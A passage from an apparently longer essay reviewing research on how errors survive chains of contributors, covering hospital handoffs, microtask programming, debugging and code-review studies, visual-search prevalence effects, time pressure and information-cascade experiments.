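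Orientation also tends to take longer as the chain grows, since each player adds code and notes that the next one has to read. A chain can therefore slow down even if everyone does good work. Players probably cut back on checking first. A player with two minutes left can add a small piece to the program, but will rarely have time to question how the program represents its digits. This is one way d could fall as the artefact grows.

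Ordinary programmers also lose time this way, but they have longer to make it up. *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming* (Aghayi and LaToza, 2022) cites research in which developers still had only shallow knowledge of a project after four months, and other work suggesting that fluency can take three years. It also cites a finding that people may need 25 minutes to become fully productive again after an interruption, which is as long as two and a half relay turns.

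### What the players did about it

In the early rounds, the players began labelling their contributions, for example with square brackets, and striking through text that others could skip. Newcomers could then quickly decide which parts of the document to read.

The notes on a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence became so messy that several players spent their turns tidying them and writing out next steps. A reader of the experiment later suggested making this a rule, so that every few turns one person would only organise information. The player who had described the ten-page documents replied that people had had the same idea during the game and written it into at least one document.

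That player had made the most progress where somebody had already set out a clear next step. One of the problems about prime numbers needed a routine that quickly decides whether a number is prime. A newcomer could write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

These remedies help a chain move forward, but they may do little for errors already in the work. Someone who writes a primality test from a one-line request has no reason to read the code that will use it. The player also said that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, so it is hard to turn into a self-contained step. Striking out text can be risky too, because if an early player wrongly dismisses a good approach, everyone after them will see it marked as something to ignore.

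Goldhaber and Evans did not compare chains that used these methods with chains that didn't. The player's account is one person's memory, although it agrees with what they observed in the documents.

### Facts that disappear between hospital shifts

Hospitals offer better measurements, because researchers can compare what one shift knew about a patient with what the next was told. Patient Safety Solutions' *Psst! Pass it on…How a kid's game can mold good handoffs* (2011), a newsletter column, describes a 2007 experiment by Bhabra and colleagues. They invented 12 patients with 20 facts about each, randomly assigned junior doctors to one of three handoff methods, and had them pass the information through five handoffs.

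The second column of the table gives their results. The other two columns are calculations that assume each handoff loses the same share of the remaining facts and that a chain of 41 people would lose them at the same rate.

| Method | Kept after 5 handoffs | Kept at each handoff | Kept after 40 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 2.5% | 48% | almost nothing |
| Speech, with the receiver taking notes | 85% | 97% | 27% |
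| Typed sheet | 99% | 99.8% | 92% |

The doctors who relied on memory kept about six of the 240 facts. Those who used notes kept far more, but a loss of 3 percent per handoff still adds up over a long chain.

An earlier pilot study of nursing handoffs, by Pothier and colleagues in 2005, also found heavy losses of information with speech alone and very small losses with a typed sheet. Unlike the later experiment, it found heavy losses with handwritten notes too, so the value of notes may depend on who takes them and how.

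Real staff can usually consult a patient's record, so they depend less on memory, but they still leave things out. *Clinical Handover Literature Review* (Wong, Yee and Turner, 2008) summarises a study by Ye and colleagues of three Australian emergency departments, where some required information was missing in 15.4 percent of cases. The gap worsened the patient's care in about 30 percent of those cases, although the study found no adverse medical events.

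Expectations about what might happen next are also easily lost. Wong and colleagues also describe a survey on a children's ward by Borowitz and colleagues, in which 31 percent of the doctors' responses reported an on-call event they were not adequately prepared for. In most of these cases, the outgoing doctors could have anticipated the problem, but the handoff left out information that would have helped. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* examined how 30 doctors handed over the same simulated patients. For a feverish patient with low blood sodium, 84 percent did not mention possible complications.

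More talk during handoffs does not necessarily help. In another study summarised by Wong and colleagues, Sexton and colleagues analysed 23 recorded nursing handoffs and found that only 5.9 percent of the content concerned ongoing care or ward management that could not be recorded in existing documents. Some conversations seemed to add to the confusion about a patient's condition or treatment.

### Structured handoffs

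Many hospitals now use a fixed order of topics for handovers, often with a mnemonic. One such mnemonic, I-PASS, covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of actions, what might go wrong and what to do then, and finally a summary by the person taking over. The relay players discovered they needed much the same things.

Structured handover formats usually bring modest gains in what people pass on or remember. In *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, operating-room staff who changed over during surgery left out 17 to 18 percent of the information before the study and 12 to 14 percent with a checklist. Individual handoffs varied far more, omitting anywhere from none to about three quarters of the information. When rescue crews adopted a structured format in *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services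 and Pediatric Emergency Department*, the doctors who received the children remembered 16 percent more of the key information 15 minutes later.

Gains can be larger where handovers start out worse. *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients’ Handover Quality* reports that the share of trauma patients whom staff did not hand over fell from 18 percent before training to 6 percent afterwards. The average handover became about 20 seconds longer.

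It matters more whether patients come to less harm. *One chance to get it right*, a study of care at the end of life, cites a 30 percent fall in preventable adverse events with the use of I-PASS. That would be a large benefit from a change in how people talk, but the figure doesn't show which part of the method produced it. The evidence for other approaches is weaker. Smeulers, Lucas and Vermeulen (2014), in *Effectiveness of different nursing handover styles for ensuring continuity of information*, reviewed the research on nurses and found no evidence that spoken handoffs, handoffs from the chart or handoffs with the family present led to better outcomes. Research on teaching handoffs is also thin. *Developing an educational blueprint for surgical handover curricula* included eight comparative studies with a total of 303 trainees, and the only randomised trial had ten participants.

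### A faithful copy keeps the mistakes

All these results measure how much information gets through. That isn't enough to assess early errors, because a method that preserves correct entries also preserves wrong ones.

Suppose one of Bhabra's 240 facts had been wrong from the start, such as a dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5. If nobody questioned it, the error would have had about a 99 percent chance of surviving five handoffs on the typed sheet. The doctors who relied on memory would almost certainly have lost it, along with nearly all the other facts. The experiment included no planted errors, so it can't show how many the doctors would have noticed.

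Arora and colleagues compared the medication lists in 165 patient charts with the handover summaries that ten junior doctors wrote. They found that 27 percent of the medication entries disagreed with the summary. Of the original errors, 63 percent were still there after the first day, and 54 percent could have done moderate or severe harm.

The doctors therefore corrected at most 37 percent of the errors within a day, since some entries may have disappeared for other reasons, such as the end of a treatment. Even so, this may be well above the 10 percent used for d in the simple model of a chain. But unlike the relay players, the doctors had the correct list in the chart, and comparing the two lists would have exposed the error without any reasoning about the patient's illness.

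Repeating information back has the same limitation as copying it. If the outgoing nurse says 5 milligrams and the incoming nurse hears 50, repeating the dose will reveal the mistake, but if the chart is wrong and both nurses read it correctly, they will agree on the wrong dose. People seldom repeat information back anyway. Only one of the 30 doctors in the simulated handoffs rephrased what they had received, and incoming doctors repeated the details in 6 percent of cases in an emergency department that Maughan and colleagues observed.

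### What a newcomer may notice

A handoff also puts the work in front of someone who doesn't share the previous person's assumptions. This *fresh-look effect* appears in software testing, where Brady and colleagues observed that important bugs turn up soon after a program passes to a new tester. Randell, Wilson and Woodward (2011) observed 48 hospital shift handoffs and found that talking a case through showed where it needed more explanation and gave staff a chance to reflect on the shift that was ending.

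When work changes hands, there are problems for a newcomer to find. Drach-Zahavy and Hadid (2015), in *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care*, examined 200 handoffs between nurses and found dosage discrepancies in 23 percent of cases. Nearly half of the patients' files lacked some documentation.

Maughan's study gives an idea of how often the fresh look catches errors. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the researchers watched more than a hundred handoffs covering almost 1,000 patients. The outgoing doctor gave incorrect information in 0.7 percent of cases, and someone always corrected it before the conversation ended. In 0.3 percent, the incoming doctor corrected the outgoing one. Percentages this small must be shares of patients rather than handoffs, so incoming doctors made about three corrections. The researchers also recorded errors about the physical examination in 13 percent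 of handoffs and about laboratory results in 3.7 percent, which suggests that most errors passed without comment.

In those three or so cases, the incoming doctor was relying on the electronic patient record. The doctor probably needed both to be new to the case and to have a source of information other than the departing colleague. A relay player could question the inherited code but had no such source to check it against, unless they spent part of their ten minutes working out a small case by hand.

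Other evidence suggests that newcomers can be a net risk. A 1994 study described in the review by Wong and colleagues found that 26 percent of patients who suffered a potentially preventable adverse event were under the care of a doctor from another team at the time, compared with 12 percent of other patients. A covering doctor may notice something the usual team has overlooked, but also knows less about the patient and may not stay long enough to learn more. Covering doctors may also work more often at night, when other conditions also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the handoff.

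### Programming in very small pieces

If orientation takes so much effort, one solution is to give newcomers less to understand. In *microtask programming*, a developer receives a single function, a short description of what it should do, and a few minutes to add one piece of behaviour. The relay players were trying to create something similar with their lists of next steps, but here software prepares and assigns the tasks.

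Aghayi and LaToza tested the method with 28 developers, who spent four hours on the server code for an online shop. Half worked alone in their usual programming environment. The others worked in two groups of seven, had at most 15 minutes for each microtask, and could see only the function they were working on. They wrote code and tests, reviewed one another's contributions, and could reject them.

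The microtask developers finished their first task after 44 minutes on average, while those working alone took 164. Much of that gap comes from the size of the tasks, since the first microtask contained seven lines of code and the first ordinary task contained 51. The time until a developer wrote a first line is a fairer comparison, and that gap was much smaller, with 39 minutes for the microtask developers and 52 for those working alone. Those working alone spent a substantial part of their time finding their way around an existing program of about 2,000 lines, even though most of them called it straightforward.

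The groups of seven produced between five and six times as much correct behaviour as one person alone, so each member was about 25 percent less productive. That is a small loss given that the microtask developers worked on about 32 tasks each, while those working alone worked on two or three. A panel that did not know who had written the code found no significant difference in quality, although it had only two group programs to compare with 14 individual ones.

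People in these groups changed the code they inherited. Reviewers rejected about 40 percent of the contributions they examined, and only 54 percent of the code developers submitted remained at the end of the session. This is very different from a faulty line staying in place until the last of 41 turns. Some of the changes must have been corrections, but others may have been ordinary rewriting, or one developer undoing another's sound work. Aghayi and LaToza did not track individual errors, so d is unknown here too.

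Other trials were slower. In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), nine participants spent 21 hours on the microtasks they submitted and wrote 216 lines of code and 397 lines of tests. The context a worker must learn is smaller than usual but "is not zero", according to the study. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020) describes a trial at a company in which the workers also went without their regular face-to-face meetings, where they might have explained what the tasks left out.

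Someone also has to prepare the pieces. The controlled experiment did not count the time this took, but in an industrial project that Aghayi and LaToza mention, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks analysing requirements and writing descriptions before six workers built the application in four weeks. Preparation moves much of the orientation work to the start of the project and creates a new place for early errors. If a description is wrong, a worker who can see only one function may follow it exactly, write a test that confirms it, and have no way of knowing that the rest of the program needs something else.

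## Finding one wrong line under time pressure

After reading the notes and understanding the code, a newcomer has only the remaining minutes of the turn to find a fault. Success depends heavily on whether they already know there is one.

### The steps of a search

To find a bug and be sure of it, a person has to learn what the program should do, learn what it actually does, notice that the two differ, trace the difference to a line, and confirm that this line is the cause. If the relay's faulty line worked as reconstructed earlier, the steps would have been these:

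| Step | In the relay's program |
|---|---|
| Learn what the program should do | Count the step numbers of up to forty digits that contain all ten digits |
| Learn what it does | Follow a number through the code, from its first digit to the final test of its marks |
| Notice a mismatch | See that the program rejects 9876543210 |
| Trace it to a line | Find where the mark for 9 should have come on |
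| Confirm the cause | Correct the line, run the program for ten digits and get 1 |

The first two steps can use up a whole turn. Suppose a player needs two minutes for the puzzle, three for the notes and five for the code. The turn then ends before the player can start checking whether the program is right, and the next player begins again with the puzzle. These times may be too short, since one player recalled turns in which the puzzle and the notes alone took all ten minutes.

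In ordinary debugging, somebody has usually noticed the mismatch before the search begins, because a user has complained or a test has failed. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed seven professional developers and studied recordings of five others who stream their work online. The developers worked on 17 debugging tasks, nearly all of which began with a known problem. On average, they spent 12 percent of their time reproducing the problem, 13 percent writing a repair, 18 percent testing it, and the remaining 57 percent working out what the program was doing and why.

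Hirsch and Hofer (2021) asked 102 programmers about bugs they had recently fixed and found that locating a bug was harder than reproducing or repairing it. Bexell and colleagues (2024) cite studies suggesting that developers spend 50 to 70 percent of their time understanding code.

The developers whom Li and Coblenz observed saved effort by learning as little about the program as they could, using the symptom to decide what to ignore. One developer, who knew less than 5 percent of a program of over a million lines, spent 52 minutes finding out which change had introduced the faulty behaviour instead of studying that behaviour directly. This method, called *bisection*, tests a version from the middle of the program's history, then one from the middle of the half that must contain the change, and so on. With a saved version from each of 41 turns, six tests would be enough to find the turn at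 which an error entered. But each version has to run, and the tester needs a question with a known answer, such as how many ten-digit solutions there are. A relay player who had not noticed a mismatch could not use this shortcut and had no reason to suspect one line more than another.

Skill makes the second step faster. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, studied 16 programmers at one organisation and classed them as experts or novices by how well they could "chunk" a program, that is, read several lines as one unit with a single purpose. Chunking might also have hidden the relay's bug. Many correct programs of this kind begin with a blank row of marks, so an experienced reader could have recognised the pattern and not checked whether it was right in this one.

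### How long a known bug takes to find

Programmers can find a bug quickly under good conditions. In *An Exploratory Study of Computer Program Debugging* (1974), Gould and Drongowski gave 30 experienced programmers 12 one-page program listings, each with one bug that they knew was there. The median time to find it was six minutes. That fits into a relay turn, but half the searches took longer, even under these conditions. The relay's players had longer code to search and didn't know whether it had a bug.

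Larger programs take much more time. For *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues hired 12 practitioners, nearly all professional software engineers, to work on 27 real bugs in two widely used programs of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. The participants received a short report of each bug and a test that the bug caused to fail, so they too began with a known mismatch. They took an average of 32 minutes to explain a bug and another 16 to repair it. The participants reported these times themselves, and the researchers had asked them to spend about 45 minutes on each bug.

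Four of the 27 bugs were very difficult to diagnose, and three of those needed only a one-line fix. In one case, the program damaged its own memory at one point and crashed at a distant one. In others, the code lacked documentation or the participants began with a wrong guess. The small size of the relay's bug therefore does not mean it was easy to find.

The average diagnosis time in the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, 32 minutes, is just over three relay turns, but three players with ten minutes each can't do what one person does in half an hour. Suppose each player needs six minutes to get oriented. Over 41 turns, the chain then has 164 minutes for searching, about five times that average, but no single search can last longer than four minutes. If a bug takes ten minutes to find and every player starts afresh, the chain won't find it, however many players join. Players could combine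 their searches only by writing down which parts they had found to be correct, such as the final test of the ten marks, and by trusting one another's notes.

The tasks that Li and Coblenz studied also tended to last longer than a relay turn. Their median length was 27 minutes, and four of the 17 ended without a solution. However, the researchers left out streamed episodes shorter than ten minutes. The developers were also working on their own projects, which should have helped. One of them said that debugging is "a lot harder when you are not the one who actually touched the code".

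The programmer's ability matters too. Before their main experiment, Böhme and colleagues tried the tasks on five students who considered themselves advanced or expert in the programming language. Together they submitted five repairs in seven working hours, while the professionals needed less than an hour per bug.

### Repairs that pass the test

The last step, confirming the cause, is the easiest to cut short when time is running out. Böhme and colleagues received 290 repairs, and 97 percent of them passed the test that had failed before. Two of the researchers examined the code and judged only 63 percent of the repairs correct.

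Of the 108 incorrect repairs, 60 broke something that had worked. Another 22 fixed the bug only in some situations, and 19 removed the symptom without fixing the cause, for instance by deleting the instruction that raised the alarm. The remaining seven changed something that should have been left alone, such as code from an outside supplier.

About a fifth of all the repairs therefore introduced a new error, somewhat more than the 15 percent used as an illustration in the model of survival. A bad repair can also leave the old error in place and make it harder to find. The next contributor receives a program that passes its test and a note that the bug is fixed, so they no longer see the symptom that could have guided a search.

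The participants had some sense of when they were wrong. On average, ten of the 12 confidently gave essentially the same explanation of a bug, while those who gave a different explanation were only slightly confident. In a chain, that doubt would help the next person only if the repairer wrote it down.

### Reading code that may have no bug

In *code review*, programmers read a colleague's changes before a project accepts them, and they normally have to look for errors without a symptom to guide them. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to five files of 44 to 63 lines each in an online experiment. The researchers had planted two bugs but told the reviewers nothing about them.

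One bug was in the code that calculated a shop's discounts. According to a comment above it, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the code gave the discount only to levels above 2. The other bug was a missing instruction in a list of shipping costs, which made the program charge British customers twice. Of the 106 reviewers, 49 percent found the discount bug, 47 percent found the shipping bug, and 28 percent found neither.

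The discount bug is much like the relay's. It is in a single line that looks normal, and most customers still get the right price. The reviewers had the advantage of a comment describing exactly what the code should do, but half of them missed the bug. They could take as long as they wanted, while each relay player had only ten minutes in total. The researchers excluded reviewers who made no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the task.

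Security flaws are hard to find even for people whose only task is to look for them. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws of three common types, and none of them found all seven. If each developer had an 80 percent chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, about six of the 30 would have found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may have differed partly in how readily they reported a flaw.

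Spreadsheets give similar results, although their users often have no training in programming. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and, working alone, found 63 percent of them.

These rates show roughly what attentive readers can do when checking is their only job and the piece of work is small. In an ordinary relay turn, d was probably much lower, because a player also had to extend the program and might spend the turn writing new code without ever reading the faulty line. If a chain's members did find errors at anything like these rates, few errors would survive. At 50 percent per turn, an error would have only a 3 percent chance of getting past five independent readers.

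Knowing what to look for also helps. Braz and colleagues asked 146 participants to review code that failed to check properly what users typed in. A significant number of those who missed the flaw found it after the researchers warned them it was there. Everyone who took a second look had been warned, so some might have found the flaw without the warning. Many participants still failed to find it when the code did not suggest a familiar kind of attack.

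### Position and amount of code

Most review tools list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether this affects what reviewers find. About half the reviewers saw the file with the discount bug first and the file with the shipping bug last, and the others saw them the other way round.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
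|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug is unlikely to be due to chance. The study's abstract reports it as 64 percent lower odds of finding the bug, which can sound larger than it is, because odds are the ratio of people who found the bug to people who didn't. The probability of finding it fell by about 40 percent. The difference for the shipping bug was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that position matters for every kind of error.

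Reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Reviewers who spent longer on the whole review were not measurably more likely to find either bug. This is only weak evidence about the value of extra time, because the experiment did not assign reading speeds, and slow reviewers may have been either careful or confused. About three quarters of reviewers said that file order had made no difference to whether they found the bugs.

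Records from real projects show a much smaller effect. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 proposed changes from 182 projects and checked whether each file was later part of a bug repair. In first position, 56.7 percent of files were, compared with 61.5 percent in thirtieth position. A file that needs a later repair did not necessarily contain a bug at the time of the review, and the measure is clearly loose, since more than half the files in both positions meet it. Alphabetical order also tends to group files of the same type, so position may partly reflect the kind of code a file contains.

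The amount of code had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file in a change reduced the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, ten more files reduce the odds by 60 percent. Dilution like this would make d fall as an artefact grows. Yet files in changes of about ten files were the least likely to need a later repair, while files in very small and very large changes were more likely to need one. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not show reviewers enough context. Files with more comments were no less likely to need repair, perhaps because complicated code attracts both comments and bugs.

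Reading order matters most in a chain when everyone reads in the same order. If each newcomer starts at the top of the program and runs out of time before the end, the same lines go unread in every turn. Forty-one readers then protect the last part of the program little better than one reader would. Goldhaber and Evans published a picture of the relay's code with the faulty line highlighted, but they do not report where players began reading, so this is only a possible explanation of the bug's survival.

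### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated search of airport baggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as large when 1 percent of the images contained a target as when 50 percent did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

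Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, note that people decide more quickly that a target is absent when targets are rare, which suggests that they give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and they attribute the misses of rare targets mainly to wandering thoughts.

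The effect is difficult to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. This also led to more false alarms.

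None of these experiments used code. A baggage screener looks at one image after another, knows roughly what a knife looks like and gives a yes or no answer each time. A programmer may spend an hour on a single program and has to work out what would count as an error. Screeners also learn to expect nothing after a long run of empty images, and a ten-minute turn has no close equivalent to that. It would therefore be wrong to assume that programmers miss four times as many bugs when bugs are rare.

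The decision to stop looking is more likely to carry over. A relay player who received a program that ran without error messages had little reason to expect a fault and might have moved on to new work after a quick look, while one who found a rejected answer in the notes had good reason to keep searching.

Experiments with planted errors may also overstate how well people check everyday work. In the study by Gould and Drongowski, every page had a bug and the programmers knew it. Even participants who are told nothing may suspect that the researcher has planted an error. Someone who reads ordinary code all week and seldom finds a serious error has no such reason to suspect one.

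### Time pressure in software work

One of the relay players recalled feeling a lot of pressure in each turn, partly from the time limit and partly from working with other people. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers on how time pressure affects software work. Most of the high-quality studies found that people got more done in the time they had, but the quality of their work fell.

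The higher productivity conflicts with many project-planning models that companies use, which assume that a tighter schedule increases the total hours needed. Both could be right if people under pressure save time by leaving errors for others to repair after the researchers have stopped counting. Kuutila and colleagues found that the effects of time pressure most often came to light during quality assurance, when a team checks its finished work. In a chain, the person who saves the time is rarely the one who makes the repair. A player who skips a test case gets more code written before the handoff, but someone later has to explain the wrong answer.

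The studies in the review mostly concern projects with deadlines, where the pressure usually came from misjudging how much work a project would take. Relay players had no deadline for the puzzle as a whole and could leave it unfinished without consequences. Their ten-minute limit may have helped the bug survive by leaving too little time to complete the search, or by leading players to write new code instead of checking the old. Longer turns would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second, since players could spend the extra minutes extending the program. If some ten-minute turns were reserved for checking, those players wouldn't need to add anything, but they would still have to understand the program and find the fault before their time ran out.

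## Whether later contributors correct or copy what they inherit

A contributor who has time to question inherited work may still have good reason to leave it alone. If several people have already accepted a line of code, that is some evidence that it is right, and a newcomer with a vague doubt has to weigh that evidence against a few minutes of their own thinking. Economists and psychologists have studied this choice using simpler tasks than programming. People copied early mistakes in some of these experiments and steadily removed them in others.

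### Information cascades

In 1992 the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how sensible people can settle on a wrong answer by watching one another. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* explains their argument by distinguishing private information, which a person gets by examining the matter themselves, from public information, which includes other people's earlier choices. An *information cascade* begins when the public information outweighs anything the next person could learn privately, so their best choice is to follow the others.

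Suppose people say, one after another, whether A or B is correct, and both are equally likely at the start. Each person receives a private signal that is right two times in three. They hear the earlier answers but not the signals behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own signal.

The first person reports their signal, and so does the second, because a disagreement between the two would be a tie. The third person therefore knows both signals. If both people said A, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A, since each signal doubles them. A contrary signal would only cut the odds to 2 to 1, so the third person says A whatever their own signal is. The fourth person learns nothing from that answer, so they are in the same position as the third and also say A, as does everybody after them.

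| First two signals | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Everyone else gives the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Everyone else gives the wrong answer |
| One of each | 4/9 | The signals cancel out, and the third person starts afresh |

Each time a chain starts afresh, it is four times as likely to enter a right cascade as a wrong one, so in the long run four chains in five settle on the right answer and the rest on the wrong one. After ten people, fewer than 2 percent of chains are still unsettled. A general formula in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives the same figures.

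One person alone would be right 67 percent of the time, and a chain of 41 is right 80 percent of the time. If the same 41 people wrote down their signals without hearing one another and took a majority vote, they would be right about 99 percent of the time. The chain does worse than the vote because nearly everyone in it keeps their signal to themselves, even though each person makes the best choice available.

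### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with two urns that held different mixtures of coloured balls. They chose an urn at random, privately showed each participant one ball from it, and paid those who guessed the urn correctly. The participants guessed in turn and knew the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow them.

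Some participants did not follow the cascade, however. According to Goeree and colleagues, those whose own ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than 25 percent of the time. Nearly 5 percent of those whose ball agreed with the cascade also went against it.

Anderson and Holt's chains had only six people. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 chains of 20 or 40 people, with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. A cascade began in every chain, but in 297 of them somebody broke it. On average, 84 percent of the people who broke a cascade had a signal that contradicted it, so a break gave later participants some of the evidence that the cascade had hidden. When a chain then settled on the other answer, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

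A wrong cascade is more likely to break than a right one because two thirds of the private signals contradict the group, compared with one third in a right cascade. If people go against the group at the rates from the shorter chains, 25 percent of the time with a contrary signal and 5 percent otherwise, the next person has an 18 percent chance of breaking a wrong cascade and a 12 percent chance of breaking a right one.

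*Majority rules*, a review of research on how people use others' opinions, attributes these breaks partly to random choices and partly to people giving their own signal too much weight. In the example above, someone who follows a contrary signal against a cascade will be wrong two times in three, but their choice gives everyone after them new information. A chain may therefore need some members who trust their own doubts more than is good for their individual results.

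### Seeing the reasons as well as the answer

In a cascade, people see one another's answers but not the reasons for them. A relay player received the whole program and could, in principle, work out whether a line was correct regardless of how many others had accepted it. But a player who cannot follow the code in ten minutes has to rely on the fact that earlier players left it alone.

An unchanged line of code is weaker evidence than a guess in the urn experiment. According to *Agenda Setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes*, deferring to others is rational on the assumption that their judgments reflect evidence of their own. Every participant in the urn experiment saw a ball and had to guess. In a chain of programmers, one person may leave a line unchanged after checking it and another without reading it, and the next programmer can't tell the difference.

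Suppose that people who check an entry leave it alone 80 percent of the time if it is right and 50 percent of the time if it is wrong. If five such people in a row leave it alone, the odds that it is right become about ten times higher. If all five leave it alone without reading it, the odds don't change, but the entry's history is the same in both cases.

In the three experiments of *Information on judgment invariance influences contributors' opting-in behavior in sequential collaboration*, participants learned how many times in a row earlier people had left an estimate unchanged. The higher the number, the less often participants changed the estimate and the smaller their changes were. The researchers expected knowledge of the subject to weaken this effect. The first experiment supported this, the second supported it only in part, and the third showed the reverse, possibly because some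 participants had not taken the task seriously. The experiments used numerical estimates, not programs, but a software project's change history gives developers the same kind of information.

### Workers who build on one another's answers

*Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared chains of workers with people working alone. The workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts for small tasks.

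One task was to describe a photograph in at most 500 characters. For each of 30 photographs, six workers wrote descriptions in a chain, and another six each wrote one from scratch. In the chain, five other workers compared each new version with the best so far, and the next writer saw only the version they chose. Workers picked the best of the six separate descriptions by similar votes. Other workers then rated the results out of ten, and the descriptions from the chains scored 7.9, compared with 7.4 for those written separately.

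The chains' descriptions were also longer, averaging 336 characters compared with 241, and raters preferred longer descriptions. Once Little and colleagues allowed for length, the difference disappeared. The workers in the chains had mainly added facts, as the task called for, so the result is weak evidence about whether they corrected mistakes. In about 31 percent of turns they mostly wrote new text at the end, and in 17 percent they appeared to ignore the inherited description and start again. Voting also protected these chains, since a worker who made a description worse would usually lose the vote, whereas the relay had no such vote between turns.

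A second task, inventing company names, showed more copying. In a chain for an online chat company, the first worker put the word "chat" in all five of their suggestions, and so did the next two workers. Three workers who named the same company without seeing earlier suggestions used it in three of their 15 names. Names from the chains had slightly higher ratings on average, but for four of the six companies the best name came from somebody working alone.

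### A warning that became an invitation

The third task, reading blurred text, had a right answer. Little and colleagues wrote 12 short passages, blurred them until many words were illegible on their own, and asked workers to type what they could read. Sixteen workers took turns on each passage, and each saw the latest guess for every word. Another 16 each worked on the passage alone. The final text used the most common guess for each word.

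The chains got 65 percent of the words right and the separate workers 62 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the chains' advantage may also have come from how the final text was chosen. A worker in a chain who left a guess alone in effect voted for it, whereas a separate worker's guess gained a second vote only if somebody else arrived at the same word. If the right word had always been chosen when anyone had guessed it, the separate workers would have scored 76 percent and the chains 71 percent, a difference that could also be due to chance.

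One chain finished with only 30 percent of the words right. Its passage began with a warning:

| Original | After 8 workers | After 16 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Please | Please | Please |
| do | do | do |
| not | ask | ask |
| touch | (no guess) | about |
| anything | anything | anything |
| in | you | you |
| this | need | need |
| house | me | me |

The original went on to describe everything in the house as old and expensive, whereas the chain's version continued with an assurance that everything was "going fine".

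By the eighth turn, the wrong words made each other look right. Someone who read "ask" had good reason to expect "need" a few words later, and "need" made "ask" more plausible. The ninth to sixteenth workers filled gaps with words that suited the mistaken reading, such as "about". Workers could put a star in front of a word they doubted, but this did not help, because at the end "me" still had a star while "ask" and "need" had none.

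The passage was readable despite the blur, since several people who worked on it alone got almost all of it right. A worker on another passage commented that "it's hard to see anything else but the words already there". Workers in the chains also spent less time on the task, an average of 130 seconds compared with 159 for those working alone, perhaps because a page of filled boxes looks nearly finished.

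This chain is one of 12 and was chosen because it went wrong. On average, the chains did no worse than the separate workers. It is still the closest parallel to the relay's bug in these experiments, because an early mistake produced something that made sense and later workers extended it. Little and colleagues noticed that workers rarely changed earlier guesses. They suggested running several chains separately at first and continuing only the best one, or hiding some guesses at random so that later workers would have to read those words for themselves.

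### Chains that become more accurate

Psychologists have found much better results with *sequential collaboration*, a simplified version of how people edit Wikipedia. Mayer and Heck (2022), in *Sequential collaboration*, had chains of four to six people answer general-knowledge questions or place European cities on a map. Each person saw the latest answer and could change it or leave it alone, but didn't know their position in the chain or how often others had changed it.

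The answers became more accurate along the chain, and people made fewer and smaller changes. The final answers were about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent answers. Such an average is hard to match because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

Mayer and Heck attribute this to people being able to leave an answer unchanged. In the urn experiment, everyone had to make a guess, even if they had little to contribute. Here, someone who knew nothing about where Rome is could pass the answer on, and someone who did know could move it. Knowledgeable people would then have more influence on the result, without anyone having to identify them.

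Mayer, Broß and Heck (2023), in *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 281 people placed 17 cities on maps without help, to measure their knowledge. They then saw 40 more cities already marked on maps 800 pixels wide. They believed earlier participants had placed the marks, but the researchers had put each one either in the right place or 40, 80 or 120 pixels away. The more people knew, the more often they moved a mark and the more they improved its position.

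Knowledgeable participants moved correct marks more often than other participants did, although Mayer and colleagues had expected them to leave those marks alone. Participants may have felt that the researchers wanted them to move marks, and they had no way of knowing that a quarter were already correct.

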